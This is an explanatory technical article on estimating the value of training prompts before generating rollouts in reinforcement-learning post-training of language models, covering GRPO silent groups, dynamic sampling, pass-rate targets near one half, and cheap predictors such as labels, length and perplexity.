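# Predicting a Training Prompt's Value Before Spending Compute on It

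## How alignment training spends compute on prompts

Developers build a large language model in two phases. Pretraining teaches the model to continue text from a large corpus, and post-training shapes it into an assistant that follows instructions, declines harmful requests and works through problems step by step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides post-training methods into three groups. In instruction fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference fine-tuning, it learns from judgements about which answers are better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether its answers are right.

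Preference fine-tuning and RLVR both use prompts, which are questions or tasks. A prompt itself takes almost no compute, but the responses take much more. For each prompt, a model writes several answers, sometimes thousands of words long, which then have to be scored. Many of those answers have little or no effect on the model. A developer who could predict which prompts would lead to such answers could spend the compute on other prompts.

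### One prompt, one training step

DAPO-Math-17K is a public set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. In one of them, x² + y² − 22x − 16y + 113 = 0, the smallest possible x has the form k − m√n, and the task is to find k + m + n, which is 19. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewrote their problems this way in *DAPO* so that every answer is a whole number, which a program can check easily.

Researchers call the model being trained, in its current state, the *policy*. A training step begins when the system draws this problem along with a few hundred others. The policy then writes G responses to the problem. Each complete response is a *rollout*, and the G rollouts form a *group*. The rollouts differ because the policy picks its words partly at random. Yu and colleagues drew 512 prompts at a time and generated 16 rollouts for each, 8,192 in total.

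The next step is to score each response. For mathematics, a *verifier* (a program that marks a response right or wrong) compares the final number with the correct answer, 19. No such program exists for open conversation, so developers use either a *reward model*, a second model trained on human preferences to give responses a numerical score, or a general language model as a judge. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes using symbolic comparison for mathematics, test cases for code, and a 32-billion-parameter judge that scores chat responses between 0 and 1.

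The training algorithm now turns rewards into *advantages*. An advantage sets how strongly, and in which direction, the update pushes on a response. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) computes it by comparing each rollout with the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

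Suppose G = 8 and three of the eight responses reach the correct answer, 19. With a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, or about +1.29, and each wrong one gets about −0.77. The update makes the three correct responses more probable and the five wrong ones less probable. The system then copies the new weights to the machines that generate text, and the next step starts with fresh rollouts because the old ones came from the previous policy.

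Now suppose all eight responses are correct. The mean is 1, so every numerator is 1 − 1 = 0 and all eight advantages are zero. The advantages are also zero if all eight responses are wrong. Such a group is a *silent group* (papers also call it "zero-variance" or "degenerate"). The reward contributes nothing to the update, even though the policy has written eight full responses and the verifier has checked them.

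Between these extremes, the signal depends on the share of correct responses. Sudalairaj, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) show in *sGPO* that when n of G responses are correct, each correct response has an advantage of √((G − n)/n), which is 2.65 when one of eight responses is correct and 0.38 when seven are. Some recipes, including the one in *Olmo 3*, don't divide by the standard deviation because doing so inflates advantages on prompts that are much too easy or too hard. Without that division, a group of eight with three correct responses gives each correct response an advantage of +0.625 and each incorrect one −0.375. If all the responses are correct or all are incorrect, the advantages are zero under either rule.

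Silent groups are common. *EP-GRPO* (2026) analysed the logs of a standard GRPO run on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, with G = 8. Of 16,882 training steps, 58.77% produced silent groups, which used more than 46 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in it. The share can also fall. In a sparse-reward experiment in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), about 90% of groups were all wrong at the start, and that fraction shrank as the policy improved. The share depends on how hard the prompts are for the policy at that moment.

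Silent groups can still be of some use in training. Some recipes penalise the policy for drifting from a reference model, and that penalty still applies to a silent group. *Target Policy Optimization* found that when a recipe reuses one batch for several updates, silent groups can help pull the policy back towards the state that generated the batch. Silent groups are harder to define when a reward model or a judge does the scoring, because scores on a continuous scale rarely tie exactly, but eight nearly equal scores still give little reason to prefer one response to another.

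### Pairs for DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and doesn't use advantages. One common way to make a pair is to generate several responses, score them with a reward model or a judge, and keep a high scorer as chosen and a low scorer as rejected. The update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against a frozen reference model. Lambert calls this type of loss contrastive because it comes from comparing examples.

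A prompt whose responses all score alike makes a poor pair, because DPO learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. For its reasoning models, *Olmo 3* skipped scoring and ensured a difference by taking chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint (a saved state of the model) to imitate only the chosen responses lowered its benchmark average from 70.3 to 64.5. From the same starting point, DPO on the pairs raised the average to 72.9. This form of DPO spends compute on generating responses only once, before training, whereas GRPO needs new ones at every step.

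### Why generation dominates the cost

A language model generates one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. The update works on finished text, so it can process all the tokens of a response in parallel. This makes generation slower than the update, especially for long responses. In a system that waits for the whole batch, one very long response can delay all the others.

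In one of the main *Olmo 3* runs, a training step took about 1,000 seconds on average, of which the update took 125. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used 20 server nodes for generation and 8 for training, but the training nodes still spent 75% of their time waiting for rollouts, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that generating rollouts used 87% of the energy for that model's own post-training, meaning its DPO and RLVR stages.

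The share of step time spent generating rollouts depends heavily on the workload. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90%, with the highest figures for long outputs. Its own tests found 49% for shorter responses and 58% for longer ones.

Sudalairaj and colleagues count differently. Generating a token takes far fewer arithmetic operations than training on it, and they estimate that generating eight trial responses to every prompt in a dataset takes about 7% of the compute of their baseline run. The two accounts are compatible because generation is slow and there is a great deal of it. Outside mathematics, rollouts can also use other resources. In *Follow the Mixed Groups*, Duncun, Ellison and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions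 with a search tool, allowing up to five searches and five page reads per rollout. When a group turns out to be silent, its rollouts have already used their searches.

### Three moments to drop a prompt

Gholipour and colleagues compared 80 methods for cutting this bill. They define rollout efficiency as the cost of reaching a given level of model quality, and they divide the methods between two levers. The system lever makes the same rollouts cheaper to run. It covers five families:

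- overlapping generation with training;
- matching work to suitable or spare hardware;
- balancing long and short responses across machines;
- cutting responses short;
- speculative decoding, where a cheap source drafts tokens and the policy verifies them.

The algorithmic lever reduces the number of rollouts that learning requires, by selecting among either finished rollouts or prompts. Methods can also be classified by the source of waste: idle machines, a few very long responses, rollouts that turn out uninformative, or prompts that were unlikely to be informative. Only 12 of the 80 methods report gains on both levers, which makes their headline speedups hard to compare.

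Predicting a prompt's value belongs to the prompt-selection family. How much it can save depends on when the decision falls.

| Moment of the decision | Evidence to decide on | Cost of a dropped prompt | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before generation | Prompt text, past results, a predictor's estimate | The prediction | Generation, scoring and update |
| After a few trial rollouts | Rewards of the trial rollouts | Trial rollouts and their scoring | The rest of the group, and the update |
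| After full generation | Rewards of the whole group | Full generation and scoring | The update only |

GRESO, which Gholipour and colleagues treat as representative of the first row, skips prompts whose recent reward history suggests they will produce another silent group. A filter that runs before training does not necessarily belong in that row. For the 7-billion-parameter *Olmo 3* reasoning model, the developers generated eight rollouts per prompt from the starting checkpoint and removed every prompt with a *pass rate* (the probability that the policy's response is correct) above 62.5%. This filter used real rollouts, but the developers generated them only once and relied on the result for the rest of the run while the policy changed.

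*SPEED-RL* (2025) belongs in the middle row. The policy generates a few screening responses to each prompt and completes the group only if they include both right and wrong answers. Such a small sample can rule out useful prompts. If the policy solves a problem one time in ten, four screening responses will all be wrong about 66% of the time and the prompt will be dropped, whereas a full group of eight would be all wrong about 43% of the time. *Selective Rollout* (2026) proposes a variant that uses partial responses to predict which groups will give no training signal and stops them early.

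The option in the last row saves the least compute. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) notes that a training system normally computes the full gradient of a zero-advantage response before multiplying it by zero, so dropping the response beforehand does save work. But that work is not the bottleneck where the training machines sit idle three quarters of the time.

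### Dynamic sampling

The best-known method of selection after full generation is dynamic sampling, which Yu and colleagues introduced in their DAPO system. The system draws prompts, generates a full group of responses for each, scores them, discards the silent groups and adds the rest to a buffer. It repeats this until the buffer holds a full batch, then updates the policy. If half of all groups are silent, filling a batch of 512 useful groups takes about 1,024 groups, or 16,384 responses at G = 16.

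Dynamic sampling was meant to stabilize training as much as to save compute. Yu and colleagues saw the number of all-correct prompts rise during training, which left fewer groups contributing to each update and made the updates noisier. Adding dynamic sampling raised their model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50, the largest gain in a series of changes that began from a score of 30. They added it last, so the eight points measure its effect on top of the other changes. In experiments by Duncun and colleagues, with a smaller model and six benchmarks, dynamic sampling beat plain GRPO by one point, 46.2 to 45.2.

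Researchers disagree about how much extra compute the discarded groups require. Yu and colleagues report no significant effect on total training time, because the policy needed fewer steps and because extra rollouts can use idle capacity in a system that waits for its slowest response. The second reason does not apply when a system overlaps generation with training and keeps its generating machines busy, as the *Olmo 3* system does. Others found the extra compute substantial. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a model for Chinese school mathematics, reports up to 3 to 9 times more samples per batch. Many of the surplus groups were usable but did not fit in the batch, and the team tried saving those for the next one.

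Some researchers also doubt the benefit. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked around step 75, after which the run with dynamic sampling did worse than the run without it. According to *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), a fixed group size tends to discard the hardest prompts along with the easiest, which narrows training to problems of medium difficulty.

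*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes a side effect of discarding all-wrong groups. On a prompt with a pass rate of 5% and G = 8, a wrong response has about a 70% chance of being in an all-wrong group, where its advantage is zero. Discarding those groups makes the average penalty on the remaining wrong responses about 3.3 times larger. The average advantage of correct responses barely changes, because on a hard prompt nearly all of them are already in mixed groups. The policy therefore learns more about which answers to avoid than about how to reach the right one.

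Even so, dynamic sampling is reliable. It keeps a group only after checking that its rewards are mixed, so it makes no forecasting errors. That makes it the natural baseline for any predictor, which has to find enough of the same prompts using less compute than dynamic sampling spends on the groups it discards. The predictor of Duncun and colleagues used 1.14 times the rollouts of plain GRPO on mathematics, 29.6% fewer than dynamic sampling. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty Be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, matched dynamic sampling with 21% of its rollouts on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle.

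A predictor must therefore estimate a prompt's value using less compute than measuring it would take. That value depends on both the prompt and the policy, so it shifts with every update. Chance also limits prediction. If the policy solves a problem nine times in ten, all eight attempts in a group will still succeed about 43% of the time, providing no training signal. Even a predictor given the exact pass rate could not identify those groups in advance.

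## Choosing the quantity to predict

The designer of a predictor has to decide what the number it returns for each prompt should estimate. Suppose the policy solves one problem half the time and fails only because of mistakes in how it writes the final answer. It solves a second problem one time in ten, using a method that many other problems require. The first problem will almost always give a mixed group, with both right and wrong responses, so it looks like the better choice for the next training step. The second will often give a silent group, but training on it may improve the policy's results on other problems more.

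Papers on prompt selection measure a prompt's value in at least five ways:

- the pass rate p;
- the reward variance, which equals p(1 − p) when the reward is 1 for right and 0 for wrong;
- the *mixed-outcome probability* U(p), the chance that a group contains both right and wrong responses;
- the expected size of the gradient, which sets the direction and strength of the update to the model's weights;
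- the benefit to the policy's performance on other tasks.

Ranking prompts by pass rate p only sorts them from easy to hard, but many predictors estimate p first because the next two quantities are simple functions of it. The gradient also depends on what the responses contain, and the benefit to other tasks depends on the rest of the training run. Some papers call U(p) "learnability", but that word is better kept for how much the policy's reward on a prompt rises with further training.

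### How often a prompt gives a mixed group

Each rollout is correct with probability p, independently of the others. All G rollouts are correct with probability p^G, and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. These two outcomes can't happen together, so the chance of a silent group is their sum, and the chance of a mixed group is

U(p) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With G = 8 and p = 0.5, each of the two terms is 1/256, so U is 0.992. With p = 0.05, the chance of eight wrong responses is 0.95^8, or about 0.663, so U is about 0.337. A prompt with p = 0.95 has the same U, because swapping right and wrong leaves the formula unchanged.

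U(p) treats a group with one correct response and a group split four to four as equally good. Under standard GRPO there is a reason for this. Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026), in *ThinkPrior*, proved that the squared advantages add up to the same total in every mixed group. (The advantages themselves always add up to zero, so their squares are a better measure of the total push.)

Suppose C of the G responses are correct. The mean reward is C/G, so each correct response lies 1 − C/G above the mean and each wrong one lies C/G below it. The squared distances add up to

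C(1 − C/G)² + (G − C)(C/G)² = C(G − C)/G

GRPO divides each distance by the group's standard deviation, so it divides each squared distance by the variance. The sample variance is the sum above divided by G − 1, so the scaled squared distances always add up to G − 1, whatever C is. With one correct response out of eight, that response contributes 6.125 and the seven wrong ones contribute 0.125 each, for a total of 7. With four correct, each of the eight contributes 0.875, again for a total of 7.

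This result ignores the tiny constant in the denominator used for normalisation. Some code computes the standard deviation by dividing by G instead of G − 1, as in the earlier example with advantages of +1.29 and −0.77. The total is then G, which is still the same for every mixed group. With the G − 1 version, a prompt's expected total is (G − 1)U(p), so difficulty changes how often the prompt produces a mixed group but not the total for each one.

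### When p(1 − p) fits better

Recipes that skip the division by the standard deviation, such as the one in *Olmo 3*, leave the sum C(G − C)/G unchanged. In a group of eight, that sum is 0.875 with one correct response and 2 with four, so an even split now counts for more than twice as much as a single correct response. Averaging over the possible values of C gives (G − 1)p(1 − p), so p(1 − p) suits these recipes better than U(p), which suits standard GRPO.

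| Pass rate | U(p) at G = 8 | U(p) as a share of its peak | p(1 − p) | p(1 − p) as a share of its peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.992 | 100% | 0.250 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.942 | 95% | 0.210 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 0.832 | 84% | 0.160 | 64% |
| 0.1 | 0.570 | 57% | 0.090 | 36% |
| 0.05 | 0.337 | 34% | 0.048 | 19% |

Both p(1 − p) and U(p) peak at a pass rate of one half and fall symmetrically on either side. If the system knows every pass rate exactly and takes the highest-scoring prompts, the two scores select the same ones. The choice between them matters when the system draws prompts in proportion to their scores, or weighs a score against the compute that long responses take. How much it matters depends on the group size G. For groups of two or three, U(p) is an exact multiple of p(1 − p), and as groups grow, U(p) becomes flatter in the middle.

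### Uncertainty about the pass rate

In practice the system has only an estimate of p, and two prompts with the same estimate can differ a great deal. An estimate of 0.5 may describe a problem that the policy has solved in 50 of 100 attempts, or one it has never tried, which could turn out to be trivial or impossible.

A Beta distribution can represent this difference with two numbers, α and β, which act roughly like counts of past successes and failures. Its mean is α/(α + β), and larger counts make it narrower. Averaging U(p) over the distribution gives a closed form that Sha and colleagues use to rank prompts:

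E[U(p)] = 1 − (α)_G/(α + β)_G − (β)_G/(α + β)_G

Here (a)_G means a(a + 1)…(a + G − 1). The three cases below all have a mean of 0.5 and G = 8.

- Beta(1,1) treats every pass rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each fraction is 8!/9! = 1/9, so the expected value is 1 − 2/9 = 0.778.
- Beta(2,2) leans towards the middle. Each fraction is 6/110, and the expected value is 0.891.
- A pass rate known to be exactly 0.5 gives 0.992.

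The chance of a silent group therefore falls from about 22% to 11% to under 1% across the three prompts, although their mean is the same. U(p) is highest at one half, so any spread around it includes pass rates with a lower U. Putting the mean into the formula would score all three prompts at 0.992.

Uncertainty about pass rates can also make the two scores rank prompts differently. A prompt whose pass rate is known to be 0.2 has a higher mixed-outcome probability than an untried prompt with a Beta(1,1) prior, 0.832 against 0.778. But the untried prompt has a slightly higher average p(1 − p), 0.167 against 0.160.

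Ranking prompts by expected value doesn't account for what a first attempt would reveal about each one. If every prompt starts at Beta(1,1), they all score 0.778, and the ranking is arbitrary until some results arrive.

### Reward variance and the gradient

A pass rate is defined only when each response is either right or wrong, while reward variance also works with continuous scores from a reward model. Reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two responses the policy writes to the same prompt, so it is low when the policy's likely responses all score about the same.

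*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that low reward variance slows training. An earlier theorem shows that the reward gradient shrinks towards zero as the variance does, for models that turn internal scores into probabilities with the softmax function, as language models do. Razin and colleagues prove that the higher derivatives shrink too, which keeps a small gradient from growing quickly once training begins. In their bound, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the average variance to the power −1/3, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer.

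The theorem holds for any bounded reward, including continuous ones, and for the true reward as well as the reward model's score. It implies that training can be slow even when the reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly, if their scores are nearly equal. It also implies that the same reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's responses but nearly equal scores to another's, so variance measured on one policy may not hold for another. Parts of the analysis assume a simplified policy and exact gradients, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

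Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so continuous scores of 0.70 and 0.71 can produce advantages as large as scores of 0.2 and 0.9 do. The squared advantages in a group still add up to G − 1, even if the reward model can't reliably distinguish 0.70 from 0.71. The mixed-outcome probability doesn't help distinguish prompts either, since nearly every group contains some difference in score. Developers therefore use the variance itself. Chen, Aida and colleagues (2026), in *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader*, trained a model to convert Japanese document images into structured data and scored its output on a continuous scale. They kept a prompt only if the standard deviation of its rewards exceeded a floor and the mean was neither very high nor very low. *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment for LLM Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly adapts a selector that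 aims at a pass rate of 0.5. For continuous rewards, the selector picks the prompts with the highest predicted variance.

For right-or-wrong rewards, the link between pass rate and gradient is more exact. For every response there is a direction in which to move the weights that makes it more probable. Let d_right be the average direction for the policy's correct responses to a prompt, and d_wrong the average for its wrong ones. The gradient of the pass rate is

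p(1 − p) × (d_right − d_wrong)

*Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) describes how GRPO changes this. With large groups, dividing by the standard deviation amounts to dividing the gradient by √(p(1 − p)), so the expected update is √(p(1 − p)) × (d_right − d_wrong). The selection method in *CurES* (2025) scores prompts by that square root. Its runs had larger gradients than the baselines and reached the baselines' best accuracy 4.3 times faster under GRPO.

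Scores based on pass rate all omit the second factor, d_right − d_wrong. Two prompts with p = 0.5 can have very different gradients if right and wrong responses differ by a single digit for one prompt and by the whole method for the other.

### Misleading signals

A large advantage, or even a large gradient, may push the policy in an unhelpful direction. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested rewards for the intermediate steps of a solution. When they gave these rewards a high weight, the model's accuracy fell from 25% to 12%, even though the update kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.969 with a reference gradient for accuracy, where 1 means the same direction. A second gradient measure, which also allowed for noise, ranked several rewards correctly but overestimated the resulting accuracy by 0.8 to 1.8 points. Gains from prompt selection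 are often no larger than that. These experiments changed the reward and not the choice of prompts, but a prompt score based on one gradient step has the same weakness.

Errors in the answer key cause a different problem. Suppose the key contains the result of a common mistake, which the policy makes half the time. The verifier marks the mistake right and the correct answer wrong. The prompt has an apparent pass rate of 0.5 and a mixed-outcome probability of 0.992, but each update on it makes the mistake more likely.

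Random verifier errors can also make a useless prompt look informative. If the policy always solves a problem but the verifier wrongly rejects 10% of its answers, the apparent pass rate is 0.9 and U is 0.570, so more than half the groups will be mixed. Their advantages will reflect only the verifier's errors. The same applies to reward models. Razin and colleagues treat variance and accuracy as separate properties, and a model that ranks responses badly can still spread their scores widely.

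Chen and colleagues took precautions against both problems. They treated a very low mean reward as a possible sign of a faulty reference answer. Responses with invalid formatting scored zero, so a prompt could show high variance just because some of its responses broke the format. To detect this, they separately measured the variance among the valid responses.

### The evidence for one half

The formulas show which prompts give the most frequent or strongest reward signal in a single update, but they don't prove that training on those prompts produces a better model. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives another theoretical reason to choose intermediate prompts: the variance of the sampled accuracy sets a lower bound on the distance between the initial policy and the best one, and these prompts maximise that bound. The bound doesn't determine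 how well either policy will do on new problems, so the case for an accuracy of one half depends on experiments. In that paper's tests, filtering for intermediate accuracy added 4% on average over plain GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks.

The best-known experiments are in *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which varied batch size and prompt difficulty together across several models and datasets. The paper found that some intermediate batch size gives the best balance between generation time and gradient quality, and that prompts with a success rate of about 50% are the most sample-efficient. According to Papernotes' summary of the study, prompts near 50% gave a higher share of responses with non-zero advantages at 16 responses per prompt than prompts of other difficulties did at 128. Prompts near 50% therefore need fewer responses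 each, which leaves room in a fixed total batch for more prompts and more variety. The summary also reports that accuracy was highest with a target success rate of 50% and fell as the target moved away from it.

Gao and colleagues then built a selector that finds prompts near that target using a value model, a predictor trained alongside the policy. The selector either reached the highest accuracy or matched its competitors in much less time. *HeaPA* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tested its own version of the rule and found that it raised the average score from 46.5 with plain GRPO to 50.3 on one mathematics training set and from 39.9 to 43.5 on another.

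Experiments with fixed subsets of prompts support the same conclusion, though the gains are smaller. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), training on medium prompts beat training on the full set by 0.45 to 0.96 points for all three models. Training only on hard prompts lowered the average by 5.75, 11.24 and 1.07 points, which the paper attributes to problems that stayed completely unsolved.

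Singh and colleagues ran the most careful test. At each step, a small predictor scored 24 candidate prompts, and the policy trained on the six with predicted pass rates nearest one half, plus two random ones. They fixed most of their hypotheses in advance and compared runs that had generated the same number of tokens. Accuracy rose by 1.7 and 0.8 points over plain GRPO on two of six small models, and the other four showed no significant improvement. Picking at random from the same 24 candidates did not produce the gains, so they came from the choice of prompts. The two models that improved also gained 1.3 and 1.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems outside the training data.

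Selection raised the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 points in every setting at the standard learning rate, even where accuracy didn't improve, so the mixed-outcome probability alone did not predict which settings would benefit. The average difficulty of the candidates was a better predictor. The method helped significantly in four of the five settings where the average predicted pass rate was below one half, and in none of the seven where it was above. Aiming at one half shifts training towards easier prompts and away from all-wrong groups when the candidates are mostly too hard, but towards harder prompts when they are mostly easy.

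The gain also came largely from faster learning. When Singh and colleagues trained the model with the larger gain for twice as long, the gain shrank from 1.9 points to a statistically insignificant 0.5. Doubling the learning rate of plain GRPO on that model worked as well as selecting prompts.

### The case for harder prompts

*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) reports that the problems with the lowest success rates contribute most to GRPO training. It examines which prompts to include in the dataset at all when the labelling budget is limited, and this may explain part of the difference. The policy may soon always solve a prompt that starts at a 60% success rate, while one that starts at 15% can keep giving mixed groups for much longer. In a separate comparison, a problem is classed as one the starting model gets wrong if the model's accuracy on it is below 25%, so that class can include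 problems with occasional successes to learn from.

Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, tested whether the target should move during training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and let only prompts within a chosen range of pass rates affect the update. One version kept the range at 0.375–0.625 throughout. Another began with easier prompts and moved to harder ranges in stages. Each figure below is an average over three runs.

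| Training method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 64.4% |
| Fixed range, 0.375–0.625 | 64.5% |
| Staged, at 0.25–0.5 | 65.9% |
| Staged, after moving on to 0.125–0.375 | 64.1% |

Keeping the target near one half was hardly better than no selection. Moving to moderately harder prompts helped in all three runs, but moving to even harder ones lost the gain. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the target, because the staged model had first trained on two easier ranges. An easy-to-hard ordering fixed before training reached 65.2%, so the order of the prompts may account for much of the improvement.

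The right target also depends on what the developer wants to improve. Some developers care about pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which rewards a policy for sometimes solving a hard problem. Okonkwo and colleagues convert pass rates to arcsin √p, a scale on which GRPO moves most prompts at about the same speed. On that scale, pass@k rises fastest at p = 1/(2k), which is 0.5 for one attempt, 0.25 for two and 0.125 for four. Their sampler picks the hardest target that keeps the predicted share of mixed groups within three percentage points of the best available. With G = 8 and reliable estimates, that target is a pass rate of roughly one third. A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model trained with this sampler averaged 37.0 over six benchmarks, against 34.8 with plain GRPO and 35.1 with a sampler centred on 0.5, all using the same number of rollouts. Their sampler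 also tracks pass rates differently, so the gain can't all be attributed to the harder target.

Moving the target modestly below 0.5 loses little signal. At G = 8, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.25 still gives a mixed group 90% of the time. Yet when Singh and colleagues moved their target from 0.5 to 0.25, accuracy fell by 2.8 points on one model and 1.0 on the other, which wiped out the benefit of selection. Their candidates were already hard, with average pass rates of about 0.4, whereas the GSM8K problems of Li and colleagues started at about 0.66. A pass rate of 0.5 is a reasonable first target when the policy fails most of the prompts in the pool, but the evidence for any fixed target is weak when the policy already solves most of them. A short pilot run with plain GRPO is enough to find out which case applies.

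## Estimating value from the prompt text and other cheap features

The predictors that need the least compute require no training of their own. They use existing records about a prompt, one pass of the policy over its text, or at most one response. These features take so little compute compared with a group of eight long rollouts that even a weak one could save more than it uses.

### Labels, source and length

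Many datasets include human difficulty labels or list the textbook or competition each problem came from. Reading this information takes no compute. A model has more chances to make a mistake on a problem with more steps, so problems labeled harder ought to have lower pass rates.

Human difficulty ratings often don't match how hard questions are for models. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested 12 models on questions about Indian financial regulation, which annotators had labelled by the number of reasoning steps. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard questions for only three models. *Think Smart, Not Hard* (2025) compared experts' ratings of 1,000 audio questions with difficulty levels based on how many of four models answered correctly. The two agreed on 273 questions, fewer than the roughly 305 expected by chance. Of the 232 questions that experts rated hard, 92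 were easy for the models. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) found that language models internally encode human difficulty ratings much more clearly than difficulty measured from model performance.

A problem's source is no better a guide to its value, because the problem's difficulty depends on the policy. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested two 1.5-billion-parameter models on problems from MATH-500, a subset of MATH. Before any further training, Qwen2.5-Math solved 33.5% of the problems and DeepSeek-R1-Distill solved 83.1%. They left DeepSeek-R1-Distill out of their MATH-500 training runs because it had so little room to improve.

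Measuring prompt length takes almost as little compute, since it only requires counting tokens. Longer problems tend to contain more conditions, but length is only loosely related to difficulty. Jiang and colleagues print a 207-token question about income tax brackets, which Qwen2.5-Math failed in all 16 attempts, and a 211-token question about a tourist's route, which DeepSeek-R1-Distill solved in seven of 16 attempts.

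*IRDS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained three models on 20% of a pool of about 40,000 mathematics problems. For all three, choosing the problems by token length gave a lower average score than choosing them at random. Length is more useful as a baseline for scores that take more compute, which is how Sha and colleagues use it.

### Perplexity of the prompt

A language model gives each token in a text a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises how well the model predicted the whole text. For a prompt x with T tokens,

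PPL(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σ log π(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}))

where π is the policy's probability for token x_t and the sum runs over all T tokens. Suppose a prompt has four tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. On average, the policy was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. If an odd spelling lowers the last probability to 0.01, the perplexity rises to 6.3, although the problem may be no harder.

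Computing a prompt's perplexity takes far less time than writing a response, because the policy can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel. A policy may also do better on problems that resemble text it has seen before, which tend to have lower perplexity. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured the rank correlation between perplexity and pass rate on DAPO-Math-17K, with 16 attempts per problem, and found values between −0.17 and −0.23 for six models. Lower perplexity went with a higher pass rate, as expected, but even the strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ranks.

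PREPO uses perplexity to schedule prompts. At each step it draws 1,280 candidates, sorts them by perplexity and keeps 256. It keeps the lowest-perplexity prompts at the start of training, those in the middle of the ranking halfway through, and the highest-perplexity prompts at the end. The policy then generates eight rollouts for each prompt. A second component weights rollouts more heavily in the update when the policy was less certain about its next tokens.

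On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PREPO averaged 39.6 on four benchmarks after 540,000 rollouts, while random selection averaged 39.5 after 905,000. PREPO therefore used 40.3% fewer rollouts, though Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025) reported 41.2% in an earlier post. On the other models, the reduction ranged from 37% to 63%. Both methods kept 20% of the candidates at every step, so the reduction appears to come from reaching the reported score in fewer steps.

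Perplexity may have contributed little to this result. With the same number of rollouts as PREPO, the perplexity schedule alone averaged 36.8 on that model. Adding the rollout weights raised the average to 39.6, but those weights act on finished rollouts, so they don't help choose prompts. Sun and colleagues ran the same comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, but all four scores they list for the schedule alone are identical to those for random selection, which suggests a copying error.

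High-perplexity prompts also contained more non-English text, so the score partly reflects language. Average prompt perplexity barely changed during training, so it can't show which prompts have become too easy as the policy improves.

Li, Zhang and colleagues included perplexity in their comparison. The scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and each entry comes from one training run.

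| Selection rule | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.2 | 46.5 | 22.1 |
| Token length | 53.9 | 43.1 | 21.7 |
| Highest perplexity | 60.4 | 45.1 | 20.8 |
| Middle perplexity | 62.9 | 46.7 | 21.4 |

Choosing prompts of middling perplexity helped a great deal on one model, made almost no difference on another and slightly hurt the third.

Prompt entropy measures how uncertain the policy is before each token in the prompt. If the policy gives each possible next token a probability p, the entropy is −Σ p log p. It is zero when the policy is certain and about 0.69 when two tokens each have probability 0.5. Entropy is closely related to perplexity, which depends instead on the token that actually came next.

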